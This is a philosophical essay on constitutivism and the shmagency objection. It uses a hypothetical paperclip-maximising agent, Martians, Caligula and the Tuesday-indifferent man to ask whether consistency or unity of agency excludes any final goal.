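Suppose nobody in a town can get to work without operating a vehicle, so driving in this thin sense is inescapable for anyone with a job. A philosopher then counts obeying the traffic laws as part of the aim of "driving", and concludes that everyone with a job aims to obey them. Each claim about driving may be true in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can operate a vehicle to get to work without aiming to obey the traffic laws.

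Tiffany's remedy is to require the same sense of "agency" in answering both questions, which presents constitutivists with a dilemma. If someone could deliberate and act for reasons without a feature that they say is constitutive of agency, she can escape the standards that depend on that feature. If she couldn't, the feature is, according to Tiffany, too minimal to generate any substantive content.

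A commitment to valuing humanity as an end looks escapable, since plenty of people seem to deliberate without it. The instrumental principle looks much harder to escape, because it is difficult to imagine someone who pursues ends and is wholly indifferent to the means. But that principle doesn't rule out any final goal.

Still, only one of the dilemma's two claims, the one about escapable features, is true by definition. The other, that every inescapable feature is empty, could be false. A few simple axioms can have theorems that nobody expected, and a thin description of agency might have surprising consequences too. Tiffany's argument therefore can't replace an examination of the individual derivations, since one philosopher's equivocation doesn't show that the next will equivocate.

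We can apply the dilemma to the paperclip agent. It guides its actions by what it takes to be reasons, all of which ultimately concern paperclips, and it can state those reasons when asked. It seems to have everything that Ferrero's argument shows to be inescapable, yet it wants only paperclips. A constitutivist could make some feature it lacks a further requirement for agency, and so deny that it is an agent. But it would go on planning and deliberating as before, and it would be hard to see why it should care about not counting as an agent.

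### Who has to prove what?

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, defends Ferrero's argument against Enoch but thinks that Tiffany begs the question. Constitutivists don't usually start with a minimal kind of agency and then add optional extras. Korsgaard claims that nothing can act without unifying itself, and that this requires the categorical imperative. If she is right, every agent already has the richer kind of agency. Animals may have a different kind, but constitutivists can say that it is too different to involve the same commitments.

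This point has some merit. We can have a thin idea of water, as the clear liquid that fills rivers, without knowing anything about hydrogen. It doesn't follow that there are two kinds of water, one of which contains no hydrogen. Someone who says that nobody can live without water, and that water contains hydrogen, isn't equivocating when she concludes that nobody can live without hydrogen. Constitutivists may likewise think that a thin description is enough to pick out agents, and that philosophical investigation would show what else must be true of them.

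Ferrero's argument shows at most that people who ask for reasons are engaged in asking for reasons. Just as chemists had to show that water contains hydrogen, somebody still has to show that people couldn't ask for reasons without accepting the categorical imperative, or whatever else the theory includes in agency. That argument would be about what deliberation requires, and it could not rely on the fact that agency is inescapable.

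The burden of proof depends on what each side claims. Constitutivists say that certain requirements hold for everything that acts, so they have to give a reason to believe it. Tiffany can point out, without assuming that minimal agents are possible, that inescapability doesn't provide that reason. But to claim that no derivation of such requirements from agency could succeed, he needs more than the fact that we can describe agency thinly. The charge of begging the question is fair only against this stronger claim.

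If neither side can prove its claim, constitutivists are in a somewhat weaker position, because they set out to derive substantive aims from the nature of agency and would not yet have done so.

### Martians and Saturnians

Leffler presses the shmagency objection differently. He lets constitutivists define agency as richly as they like, then describes beings that fall outside the definition but still seem to have reasons. He calls them sophisticated shmagents.

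His Martians behave the way a traditional theory in the spirit of David Hume says people do. A Martian wants something, believes a certain step will bring it about, and takes the step. His Saturnians have a single kind of mental state in place of separate beliefs and desires. This state, which philosophers sometimes call a *besire*, both represents the world and moves them to behave in a certain way. Neither species tests its maxims or tries to act on principles that everyone could follow. If Korsgaard is right about agency, Martians and Saturnians aren't agents and can't, strictly speaking, act.

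Leffler stipulates that they are nevertheless intelligent and well informed. They reflect on what they do, prefer some options to others, and can explain themselves when asked. A Martian might have to choose between spending the winter somewhere painfully cold and spending it far from anyone it knows. Both facts strike it as mattering, though not equally, and after weighing them it chooses the cold place. This looks very much like having reasons and deliberating with them.

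We could reserve the word "reasons" for agents and say that Martians have only "shmeasons". Leffler replies that shmeasons would play the same role in a Martian's life that reasons play in ours, so the new word wouldn't make a difference.

If Martians have reasons, constitutivists face two problems. First, they explain reasons by the nature of agency, so they can't explain a Martian's. Second, a Martian can ask, without contradicting itself, whether it should become an agent. Ferrero's reply depended on the questioner already being an agent, which the Martian never was.

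A constitutivist might say that this doesn't matter to human beings, who could never turn into Martians. Leffler grants that we may be unable to, but thinks we should want one explanation for all reasons, and that a theory that covers only some of them is probably wrong even about ours. This is the weakest part of his case, because an explanation can be right about one kind of thing without covering others. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but an account of how feathers help birds fly isn't wrong because it doesn't apply to aeroplanes. Constitutivists can also say that different kinds of beings have different norms. Korsgaard, for example, thinks instincts do for other animals what principles do for us. Leffler answers that we can make the Martians as much like us as we need to. This helps, but a constitutivist can still ask whether beings so much like us could lack the feature in question.

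The Martians may be more useful for the content question. Tiffany needed someone who deliberates and acts without the richer kind of agency, and Leffler describes such a being in some detail. Describing it doesn't prove that it is possible, and the same was true of the paperclip agent. A Kantian could argue that anything that weighs facts and settles on a verdict is committed to a universal principle, whether it notices or not. Leffler doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it would take a lot of argument to get from beliefs and desires to the categorical imperative. That seems right, so defenders of the derivation still need to supply that argument.

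### Authority without a reason to be an agent

Some defenders of constitutivism think that inescapability was never a good answer to Enoch. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) points out that agency is easy to escape, for example by taking a pill or getting hit by a bus. You can't leave agency intentionally except by acting, but you also can't leave your office without doing something in it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable.

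Someone can escape a norm in two ways. She escapes its *jurisdiction* when she stops being the kind of thing it applies to, as a person might escape a country's tax laws by emigrating. She escapes it *normatively* if it still applies to her but gives her no genuine reason to comply. Falling asleep takes someone outside the jurisdiction of agency's standards, but it doesn't show that those standards lack authority over people who are awake.

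Silverstein thinks that a standard of agency can even give agents reason to stop applying it. People sensibly ask whether to take a nap or stop before the third martini, and a soldier may ask whether to throw himself on a grenade. If the standard were pleasure, an agent might do best by pursuing pleasure less deliberately, or by not deliberating at all for a while. This wouldn't undermine the standard, because agents who stopped for that reason would be following it. So constitutivists needn't show that being an agent is always a good idea.

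The harder case for them is a shmagent who asks whether to become an agent. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. Someone who is asleep has no reason to wake up, since waking up isn't something she could do for a reason. Squirrels do many things, but on this view they don't do them for reasons, so they have no reasons to act. It wouldn't help to say that shmagents have reasons to "shmact", because we could equally say that rocks perform "ractions" without having discovered any reasons for rocks.

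As Leffler points out, this reply is much less convincing about Martians than about rocks. Silverstein had anticipated something similar. He notes that some philosophers think a suitable belief and desire are enough for acting for a reason, but says that this is a dispute about what action is, and Enoch had promised to grant the constitutivists' view of action. That is a fair point against Enoch but not against Tiffany, who never made that promise, and the emptiness objection is largely a dispute about what action is.

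A version of Tiffany's demand also applies directly to Silverstein. He no longer relies on the claim that nobody can escape agency, but he does rely on the claim that only agents have reasons. His examples of squirrels and sleepers make this plausible if an agent is anything that can reason about what to do. They don't show that something must value humanity, or want to understand itself, to have reasons. A constitutivist who includes those things in agency has to defend the further claim that only agents in this richer sense have reasons.

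In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen rejects Enoch's assumption that the standards of agency need backing from a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no further reason to be agents. Similarly, a man with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin even if he has no reason to have a headache. Chess is different, because a player who has no reason to play may have no reason to checkmate anyone. Enoch's argument works only if agency is like chess in this respect, and that isn't obvious.

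Enoch mentions a possible related reply near the end of the 2011 chapter. Some people believe that having a moral duty just consists in being under God's command, so they don't need a separate duty to obey God. A constitutivist could similarly say that having a reason just consists in standing in the right relation to the aim of agency. Enoch doubts this is plausible, but he doesn't claim to know that it fails. Silverstein thinks it is exactly what constitutivists have been trying to say.

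If a reply of this kind works, it answers the authority objection but makes the content question more pressing. Suppose the only aim all agents share is to achieve whatever ends they have adopted. The paperclip agent would then have fully authoritative reasons to make paperclips, and no standard of agency would count against making them. Silverstein acknowledges that the worry about content is "an entirely different objection" from Enoch's.

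To avoid Tiffany's dilemma, a constitutivist would need a standard that even Martians and Saturnians couldn't do without, and that still ruled something out. Both species prefer some options to others, so a natural candidate is the requirement that preferences be consistent.

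## Do requirements of consistent preference exclude any final goal?

Consistency among preferences is probably the least demanding formal standard one could tie to agency. It is part of what Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, calls structural rationality, as is the requirement to take the means to one's ends.

If such norms apply to every agent, the nature of agency might explain them. Leffler quotes John Broome, who doesn't endorse constitutivism, as finding it plausible that we would not be agents if we were not rational. Leffler thinks explanations of this kind fail, for reasons like those he gives about Martians. But if one succeeds, and every agent ought to have consistent preferences, which final goals would that exclude?

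### The axioms of expected utility

The standard account of consistent preference comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome is just a gamble with only one possible result. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
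- *Transitivity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. (The same goes for indifference.)
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

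Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies all four behaves as if it gave each outcome a score and compared gambles by their expected score, the average of the scores weighted by probability. The emptiness objection needs only the less famous converse, that any agent who compares gambles this way satisfies all four. The converse is much easier to prove.

Any rule that gives every outcome x a real number u(x) can be used to rank all gambles over finitely many outcomes by expected score. If a gamble has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected score is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

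1. Of two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the ranking is complete.
2. If one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. So the ranking is transitive.
3. Suppose A scores higher than B and B higher than C. As the chance of getting A instead of C rises from zero to one, the expected score rises smoothly from C's score to A's. On the way it passes B's score, so there are gambles on both sides of it, and continuity holds.
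4. A gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, scores p times A's score plus (1 − p) times C's. Putting B in place of A changes only the first part of that sum, so whichever of A and B was better still is. That is independence.

The proof doesn't depend on what the numbers measure, which could be the number of paperclips, the number of happy people or the suffering of one's enemies. For any final goal that we can score this way, an agent could have preferences that serve only that goal and satisfy every axiom.

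Suppose that the paperclip agent can have either a 60% chance of ten paperclips, and otherwise none, or five paperclips for certain. The gamble scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent prefers it to the certain five. If a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets the option it chose or nothing, the scores fall to 3 and 2.5, and it still prefers the gamble, as independence requires. An agent that wants as many happy people as possible makes the same choice when the options offer people instead of paperclips. An agent that wants as few paperclips as possible scores the options at −6 and −5 and takes the certain five, which is just as consistent.

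The axioms also don't settle how cautious an agent should be. If an agent scores n paperclips as the square root of n, the gamble is worth about 1.90 and the certain five about 2.24, so the agent turns the gamble down, though it too wants only paperclips.

No such score can represent preferences that give one aim absolute priority over another. Imagine a doctor who wants to cure her patient's headache but won't accept any risk, however small, of killing him to do it. She prefers a cure to leaving the headache alone, and leaving it alone to a dead patient. Continuity then requires her to accept some tiny risk of death for a good enough chance of a cure, so her refusal violates it. The axioms therefore exclude the scrupulous doctor's preferences but not the paperclip agent's, which is slightly embarrassing. She could satisfy continuity and keep both aims if she stopped giving one of them absolute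 priority. A defender of consistency could also drop continuity, since it isn't obvious that refusing to make a trade is inconsistent.

### Maurice's holiday

Broome has argued that consistency may exclude even less than the axioms suggest. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) concerns philosophers who agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferences that go round in a circle. A constitutivist who relied only on consistency would be in much the same position as a moderate Humean.

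In Broome's example, a man called Maurice is choosing a holiday. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look circular, so Maurice seems irrational.

Maurice can reply that staying at home instead of going to Rome differs from staying at home instead of going mountaineering, because only the second is cowardly. He is then ranking four outcomes, not three, and his preferences no longer form a circle. From best to worst, the outcomes are: staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

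This is a perfectly sensible thing for Maurice to say, but anyone else could say it too. Suppose that we describe every option by what the person turned down in order to have it. Maurice's three preferences then look like this:

- home instead of Rome, over Rome instead of home
- Rome instead of mountains, over mountains instead of Rome
- mountains instead of home, over home instead of mountains

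There are now six outcomes, and each appears on only one line. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, so it doesn't apply to these. Someone whose preferences were circular through confusion could redescribe the outcomes in the same way. This is very like Hegel's point about maxims, that a man could pass Kant's test by redescribing what he was doing.

We can't solve this problem by forbidding fine descriptions of the options. In Amartya Sen's example, a guest would choose a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she takes the small one to leave the large one for her host. She isn't confused, because taking the large apple is rude only when it leaves the host with the small one, and she is entitled to care about that.

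Broome thinks there are two ways to give transitivity some force. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Both ways require a judgement about which differences justify a preference. A Humean can't restrict the content of preferences like this, because she holds that a person may prefer anything to anything. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

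James Dreier has proposed a solution on her behalf. We could ask Maurice whether he really cares about having turned down the mountains. If he does, he has four outcomes in mind and his preferences aren't circular. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't mind, he is irrational. On this proposal, the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are the same, and nobody has to judge whether those concerns are worth having.

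This seems a good reply for the moderate Humean, at least in outline, because it lets her say that a muddled person has made a mistake. But it doesn't help a constitutivist who wants to exclude goals. If an agent's own concerns decide which differences count, then transitivity requires only that it follow those concerns consistently, whatever they are. This is unusually easy for the paperclip agent, because nothing matters to it except the number of paperclips. It would treat two holidays that led to the same number as the same outcome, so it couldn't use Maurice's excuse, but its preferences would be consistent without it.

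### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

The earlier proof covered only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Once there are infinitely many, some ways of valuing paperclips do lead to contradictions.

Suppose a ticket gives two paperclips with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one to the expected number of paperclips, so the expected number is infinite, though the ticket always gives a finite number. An agent that values every additional paperclip equally, without limit, will prefer this ticket to any fixed number of paperclips.

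Now consider three principles that look like a natural extension of the axioms:

- If two gambles offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, they are equally good.
- If one gamble would turn out better than another whatever happened, it is the better gamble.
- If the agent would prefer B to A after learning how A turned out, and this is true for every way that A could turn out, then it should prefer B to A already.

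The last two are dominance principles. Suppose the agent holds one ticket, and someone offers to swap it for a separately drawn ticket with the same odds, for a fee of one paperclip.

1. Without the fee, the new ticket would be exactly as good as the old one. With the fee, it always pays one paperclip less than it otherwise would. So the agent should refuse to swap.
2. Suppose that the agent first learns what its old ticket has paid, and that the answer is 1,024. The expected value of a new ticket is still infinite, even after the fee, so the agent would rather have the new ticket. The same would be true of any other number that the old ticket could have paid. So the agent should agree to swap.

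The agent can't do both, so it has to violate at least one of the principles. If the principles are requirements on every agent, consistency excludes this way of valuing things.

Someone who thinks that every additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, without limit, faces the same contradiction as the paperclip agent. A constitutivist who used this argument to exclude the paperclip agent would also have to exclude some quite ordinary moral views.

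The paperclip agent can also escape the argument without changing what it wants. If it scores n paperclips as n/(n + 1,000), more paperclips are still always better, but the score never reaches one. The ticket is then worth between nine and ten guaranteed paperclips. An agent that had won 1,024 would keep them, so the second step of the argument fails.

The change makes the agent more careful. With a million paperclips, it has a score of about 0.999, and it would refuse a gamble with a one-in-500 chance of losing them all, no matter how many it could win. This caution does not protect others, because the agent would still turn its neighbours into wire if doing so would safely produce one more paperclip.

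We can treat any other unbounded goal in the same way. Given a score u, the new score u/(1 + |u|) ranks outcomes in the same order and stays between −1 and 1. So the dominance principles may restrict how an agent trades its goal against risk, but they don't restrict what it pursues, unless the goal itself includes an attitude to risk, as maximising the expected number of paperclips does.

### Caligula

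The proof also applies to agents with much worse goals than making paperclips. Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula, who wants other people's suffering for its own sake. He has made no mistakes of fact or logic, and his preferences are perfectly consistent. If we score outcomes by how much suffering they contain, he would choose a 60% chance of ten victims over a certainty of five, because the expected number of victims is six.

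Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so she has to accept that this Caligula may have most reason to torture people. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that we should set aside our intuitions about what counts as a moral reason, because a person's moral reasons may differ from the reasons he has overall. That would let her call Caligula's conduct immoral while denying that he is mistaken about what he has reason to do. This position is coherent, and it concedes everything that the emptiness objection claims about consistency.

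By contrast, Parfit (1984) holds in *Reasons and Persons* that some desires are irrational because of what they are desires for. He says it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something that is worth avoiding. (By "irrational" he means only open to rational criticism, which can be mild.) If the suffering of others is worth avoiding, Caligula's desire for it is irrational, however well it fits with his other desires.

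Parfit also considers a theorist who hopes to reach such verdicts without judging desires directly. This theorist says that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly, and that nobody thinking clearly would want terrible things. Parfit replies that if the second claim is true by definition, the theorist must already have decided which desires are irrational, and that if it is a prediction about people, it may be false. Constitutivists who appeal to ideal reflection also need to say whether their claims about what people would want are definitions or predictions.

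It is less clear what Parfit should say about paperclips. He allows for whims, and he is charmed by Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because they like the idea. He also says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. But he thinks it irrational to care greatly about everyone who lives within a mile of one's home and very little about anyone further away. So his standard may count against a man who helps only his neighbours but not against an agent that helps nobody. The paperclip agent counts as irrational on this standard only if a universe full of paperclips is in no respect worth wanting, and that depends on a view about value that Parfit doesn't derive from agency or consistency.

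### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational person is a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a conventional name for a day. Parfit considers the man irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

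A consistent version of this man is easy to construct. He scores each outcome as minus the total amount of pain it contains, leaving out any pain on a Tuesday. An operation with 100 units of pain scores 0 on a Tuesday, and one with a single unit scores −1 on a Wednesday. Someone who ranked gambles by their expected score on this scale would satisfy all four axioms.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, examines a similar character called Garfield, who hates having pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Podgorski agrees that something seems wrong with Garfield, but finds it hard to say what. Parfit objects that the day of the week isn't an intrinsic feature of a pain. But whose pain it is isn't an intrinsic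 feature either, and it isn't irrational to care more about my child's pain than a stranger's.

The remaining complaint is that the preference is arbitrary, meaning that the difference between the days gives Garfield no reason to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan calls the requirement to avoid arbitrary preferences an elementary matter of consistency. Podgorski thinks she is mistaken, and he seems to be right. A woman who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples has conflicting preferences. If she prefers apples to oranges for no reason, we might still object, but only by demanding a justification for what she wants. Parfit demands the same of the Tuesday man, so his verdict can exclude a goal only by going beyond consistency.

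*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's defence of the Tuesday man. She asks us to imagine in detail someone who is indifferent to Tuesday pain on every day of the week, including Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he regards his pain with the calm of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't really suffer from it, so it no longer seems so foolish of him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

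The post objects that this man isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If he lost track of time in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. The post's test for real indifference is a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that his usual calm doesn't help. If he picks Wednesday, he was only ever trying to avoid suffering, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

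This is a strong objection to Street's way of making the man look reasonable. But it relies on our intuition that choosing the worse suffering on a Tuesday is crazy, and it doesn't show that any two of his preferences conflict. He could make that choice every time and still be consistent.

Parfit's original character differs in that, when Tuesday arrives, he cares about his pain as much as anyone would. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and at midnight he starts trying to cancel it. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street points out that his earlier and later selves work against each other. His preferences may still be consistent on each day, so he could satisfy the axioms on both. If he falls short as an agent, it is because he can't stick to a plan from one day to the next.

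## Does the need to be a unified agent exclude any final goal?

A man who books an operation on Monday and tries to cancel it at midnight may have consistent preferences on each day, but he is working against himself. Perhaps some final goals are bad for a similar reason, because nobody who pursued them could be a unified agent. Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), which dates from 1999, builds an ethical theory on the need for this unity. Her book *Self-Constitution* (2009) develops the argument at length.

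### Acting as a whole

David Hume described philosophers as picturing a fight between reason and passion in the soul. Korsgaard asks where the person is in this picture. Whether passion or reason wins, the body's movement seems to be something that happened in the person, like a blush or a twitch.

She prefers Plato's comparison in the *Republic* of the soul to a city with a constitution. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if he is a soldier acting on his rulers' orders. Similarly, a movement is my action only if it comes from the procedure by which I, as a whole, make decisions. In this model, appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit, the part of the soul capable of anger and pride, carries out the decision. Even when a thirsty woman simply has a drink, her reason has accepted a proposal from her appetite.

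Korsgaard's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. An action is the work of the whole agent and not of some force within the agent.
2. So an agent who chooses between desires must identify with the principle by which she chooses. Otherwise the principle would be one more force, and she would only be watching the fight.
3. The principle can't cover this one case only. If it did, nothing would distinguish the agent from the desire she was acting on.
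4. So she must will her maxim as a universal law.
5. That is what the categorical imperative requires, so it applies to everyone who acts.

The first two steps concern only unity, and they require the agent to have some principle, though any principle would do. Step 3 adds a claim about how far the principle must reach, though Korsgaard defends it by arguing that there would otherwise be no unified agent. The last two steps draw the consequences, but these depend a lot on how much we take "categorical imperative" to include.

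### Willing for this case only

Step 3 rules out what Korsgaard calls *particularistic willing*, which is acting on a reason that has no implications for any other occasion.

This is different from having a specific principle. A maxim can include every relevant detail of a situation and still be universal, because it would apply again if they all recurred. It can also have exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. We believe that striking a match produces a flame, and if one doesn't light, we look for the draught or the damp that stopped it. Similarly, a student may decide to become a doctor because she would like the work. If everybody did this, the economy would collapse, so she has to add to her maxim that society needs more doctors. Korsgaard calls such principles *provisionally universal*, meaning that people treat them as laws but are prepared to revise them.

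Someone who willed particularistically couldn't even think "I will do whatever I feel like doing", since that is a policy covering all his inclinations. He could only go along with one desire and then the next. Korsgaard argues that there would then be no person distinct from the desires, only a heap of unrelated impulses, and so nobody to will anything.

Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, isn't convinced. People sometimes have desires about which of their desires to act on, and they can identify with those too. Korsgaard could reply that a person can always step back from such a desire and ask whether to endorse it, but the same is true of a principle, and most of us eventually stop reflecting and act.

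If a principle is just a desire of this higher kind with general content, we still need to know why the content has to be general. Garnett borrows a case from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, but when the time comes, she can't sign the papers and sides with her desire to keep him. She has no view about what other mothers should do, or about what she would do with another child. She fully understands what kind of desire she has, but she only wants to act on this one. Garnett compares the mother to her own son, who wants his blanket and wouldn't care for another just like it.

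It is hard to believe that this woman hasn't acted. The case is less persuasive about somebody who decides everything this way, and Korsgaard may be right that such a person would hardly have a will of her own.

The emptiness objection doesn't depend on whether this argument succeeds, because the paperclip agent doesn't will particularistically. Its principle is to do whatever leads to the most paperclips, which covers every occasion it will face. When wire runs short, it revises its plans to follow that principle. Korsgaard accepts that even "I will do whatever I am inclined to do" is a universal principle, and if that one qualifies, it is hard to see why the principle about paperclips wouldn't. A principle about staples would qualify as well. So even if the argument succeeds, it excludes only agents who have no principle and doesn't exclude any final goal.

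### From lawfulness to the moral law

Korsgaard doesn't claim otherwise. She distinguishes the categorical imperative, which requires only universal maxims, from what she calls the moral law, which is stricter and allows only maxims that could serve as shared rules for every rational being in "a workable cooperative system". According to Pauer-Studer's *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (2017), Korsgaard conceded in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that her argument established only the categorical imperative. She also ends the 1999 paper by saying that its argument does not by itself show that we must act morally.

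In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard tries to close this gap by also claiming that the law must range over all rational beings and that reasons must be *public*, meaning that one person's reasons can have force for other people.

Korsgaard uses a fight over an object to explain why the first claim isn't enough. Suppose you and I both want the object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it. If my reason is universal, I have to admit that you have a reason to shoot me, but I can readily accept this and conclude that I had better shoot first. Our reasons are then private, like toothbrushes, which are mostly alike although everyone needs their own. If reasons are public, your reason also counts for me, so I can't treat it merely as information about what you are likely to do.

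This second claim would constrain the paperclip agent. A wire supplier presumably has reasons to go on living. If those reasons had force for the agent too, it couldn't treat him only as a source of wire, and Korsgaard would have excluded having paperclips as one's only final concern.

An agent can regard its own reasons as public without accepting anyone else's. Korsgaard says that public reasons are roughly what other philosophers call agent-neutral reasons, which count for everybody. The paperclip agent may well think that its reason to make paperclips is like that. It wants there to be more paperclips, whoever makes them, and it may believe that everyone ought to help. Fanatics often regard their own reasons as public in this way. The agent has a problem only if it must also accept other people's reasons as reasons for itself.

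One of Korsgaard's arguments that the need to be a unified agent excludes some final goals starts from interaction. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she says that people create the public character of reasons by exchanging and sharing them. For example, when two colleagues are arranging a meeting and one says she has to collect her son at four, the other normally treats this as a reason not to meet then, and not just as a prediction that she won't turn up.

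Pauer-Studer objects that "public" can mean two things here. In a weak sense, I make my reasons public by telling you what they are, even if they are entirely selfish. In a strong sense, they are public only if all of us recognise their force. R. Jay Wallace had already objected that what makes a principle binding on me doesn't automatically settle what you have reason to do. Pauer-Studer concludes that Korsgaard's argument yields individuals who each make laws for their own conduct, but not a community with common laws. She treats the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency as such, and so gives up the claim that every agent is committed to it simply by acting.

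This objection seems right. A colleague who insisted on four o'clock would be inconsiderate, but he would still be acting. When the paperclip agent negotiates with its supplier, it understands his reasons well enough to work out what price he will accept, but it need not give those reasons any weight of their own.

### The Russian nobleman

Korsgaard's other argument for public reasons returns to unity and concerns Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He intends to give them to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age. So he signs a contract now that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to.

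In Korsgaard's view, the nobleman treats his future reasons as "tools and obstacles" and not as reasons. He is at war with himself and therefore fails as an agent. To avoid this, a person has to give weight now to the reasons she will have later, so reasons can't be private even within one life. Korsgaard extends this requirement to other people with what she calls the Platinum Rule: "Do unto others as you cannot help to do unto yourself."

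Garnett points out that a very good person could also have reason to plot against her future self. If she had strong evidence that she was about to lose her moral sense, she might have a duty to limit the damage in advance. Korsgaard can reply that this woman expects to become irrational, while the nobleman just expects to have different values. But Garnett thinks private reasons would be enough for the nobleman to see his future self as mistaken. Suppose he believes that every nobleman ought to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This gives him no reason to do anything about other noblemen's serfs, but he can still judge that his older self will be wrong to keep the land.

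The paperclip agent is in a better position than either of them, because it expects to want the same thing tomorrow as today. It can accept all its future reasons as reasons without giving the supplier's any weight. To apply the Platinum Rule, we would need to show that the supplier's reasons are related to the agent in the same way as its own future reasons, which isn't a claim about what unifies a single agent.

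### Better and worse constitutions

So far, being unified has meant having a principle. Korsgaard also needs a kind of unity that comes in degrees, because her argument seems to make bad action impossible. If only conduct that follows the categorical imperative counts as action, no action could violate it.

She answers that a bad action is defective as an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is defective as a house. The builder of that house was doing the same thing as a good builder, but did it badly. Likewise, bad actions do a poor job of unifying the people who perform them.

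Garnett accepts that houses can be better or worse, but thinks this involves a new sense of "unity" and needs a new argument. He mentions Frank Gehry's home in Santa Monica, whose parts are meant to clash, and republican constitutions, which are designed to separate powers. A house or a constitution must have unity of some kind, but it doesn't follow that Gehry's home or republican constitutions are defective.

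Korsgaard gets her scale from Plato, who ranked five kinds of soul. In the best, the aristocratic soul, reason rules for the good of the whole. The timocratic person lives for honour and may be unable to surrender even when that would be best for his city. The oligarchic person lives by prudence and suppresses his expensive desires until one becomes too strong for him. The democratic person gives each desire its turn. According to Korsgaard, these last three stay unified only because circumstances allow it.

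Her example of a democratic soul is Jeremy, a student who sits down one evening to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then enters a bookshop to look for a book whose title caught his eye. Before he finds it, his friend Neil invites him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having his beer, but he is in too much pain to study.

Jeremy wasted his evening, but it is hard to say what kind of unity he lacks. As Garnett notes, he consistently followed his principle of doing what he most wanted at the time. Garnett also imagines a just person having the same evening. Suppose the book was a rare edition his father would love, and Neil was someone whose affections he hoped to win. Each change of plan might then have been sensible, and he would still have come home with only a headache.

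### The tyrant

Plato ranks the tyrannical soul last. A single erotic desire takes it over and makes everything else serve its purposes. The tyrant looks far more unified than Jeremy, and probably more so than most people, who have jobs, families and hobbies to reconcile.

Korsgaard acknowledges in a footnote that the tyrant's problem differs from the others', because his unity doesn't depend on luck. She sees tyranny as a kind of madness, in which the tyrant relates to his obsession as a psychotic person relates to a delusion. He can organise everything around it, but he loses his grip on the world. She says this is only a sketch, and a complete argument would have to explain why a person can't successfully integrate himself under such a rule.

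The comparison with delusion doesn't fit the paperclip agent, though it might fit many human obsessives, such as a jealous husband who sees evidence of adultery everywhere. The paperclip agent has true beliefs, and it needs them, because mistakes about the world would leave it with fewer paperclips. Its desire for paperclips can't be defective in the way a delusion is, because it isn't the kind of thing that can be false.

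Perhaps the tyrant's problem is that the desire rules *him*. We then need to explain what it means to be ruled by a desire without assuming that this desire is a bad ruler.

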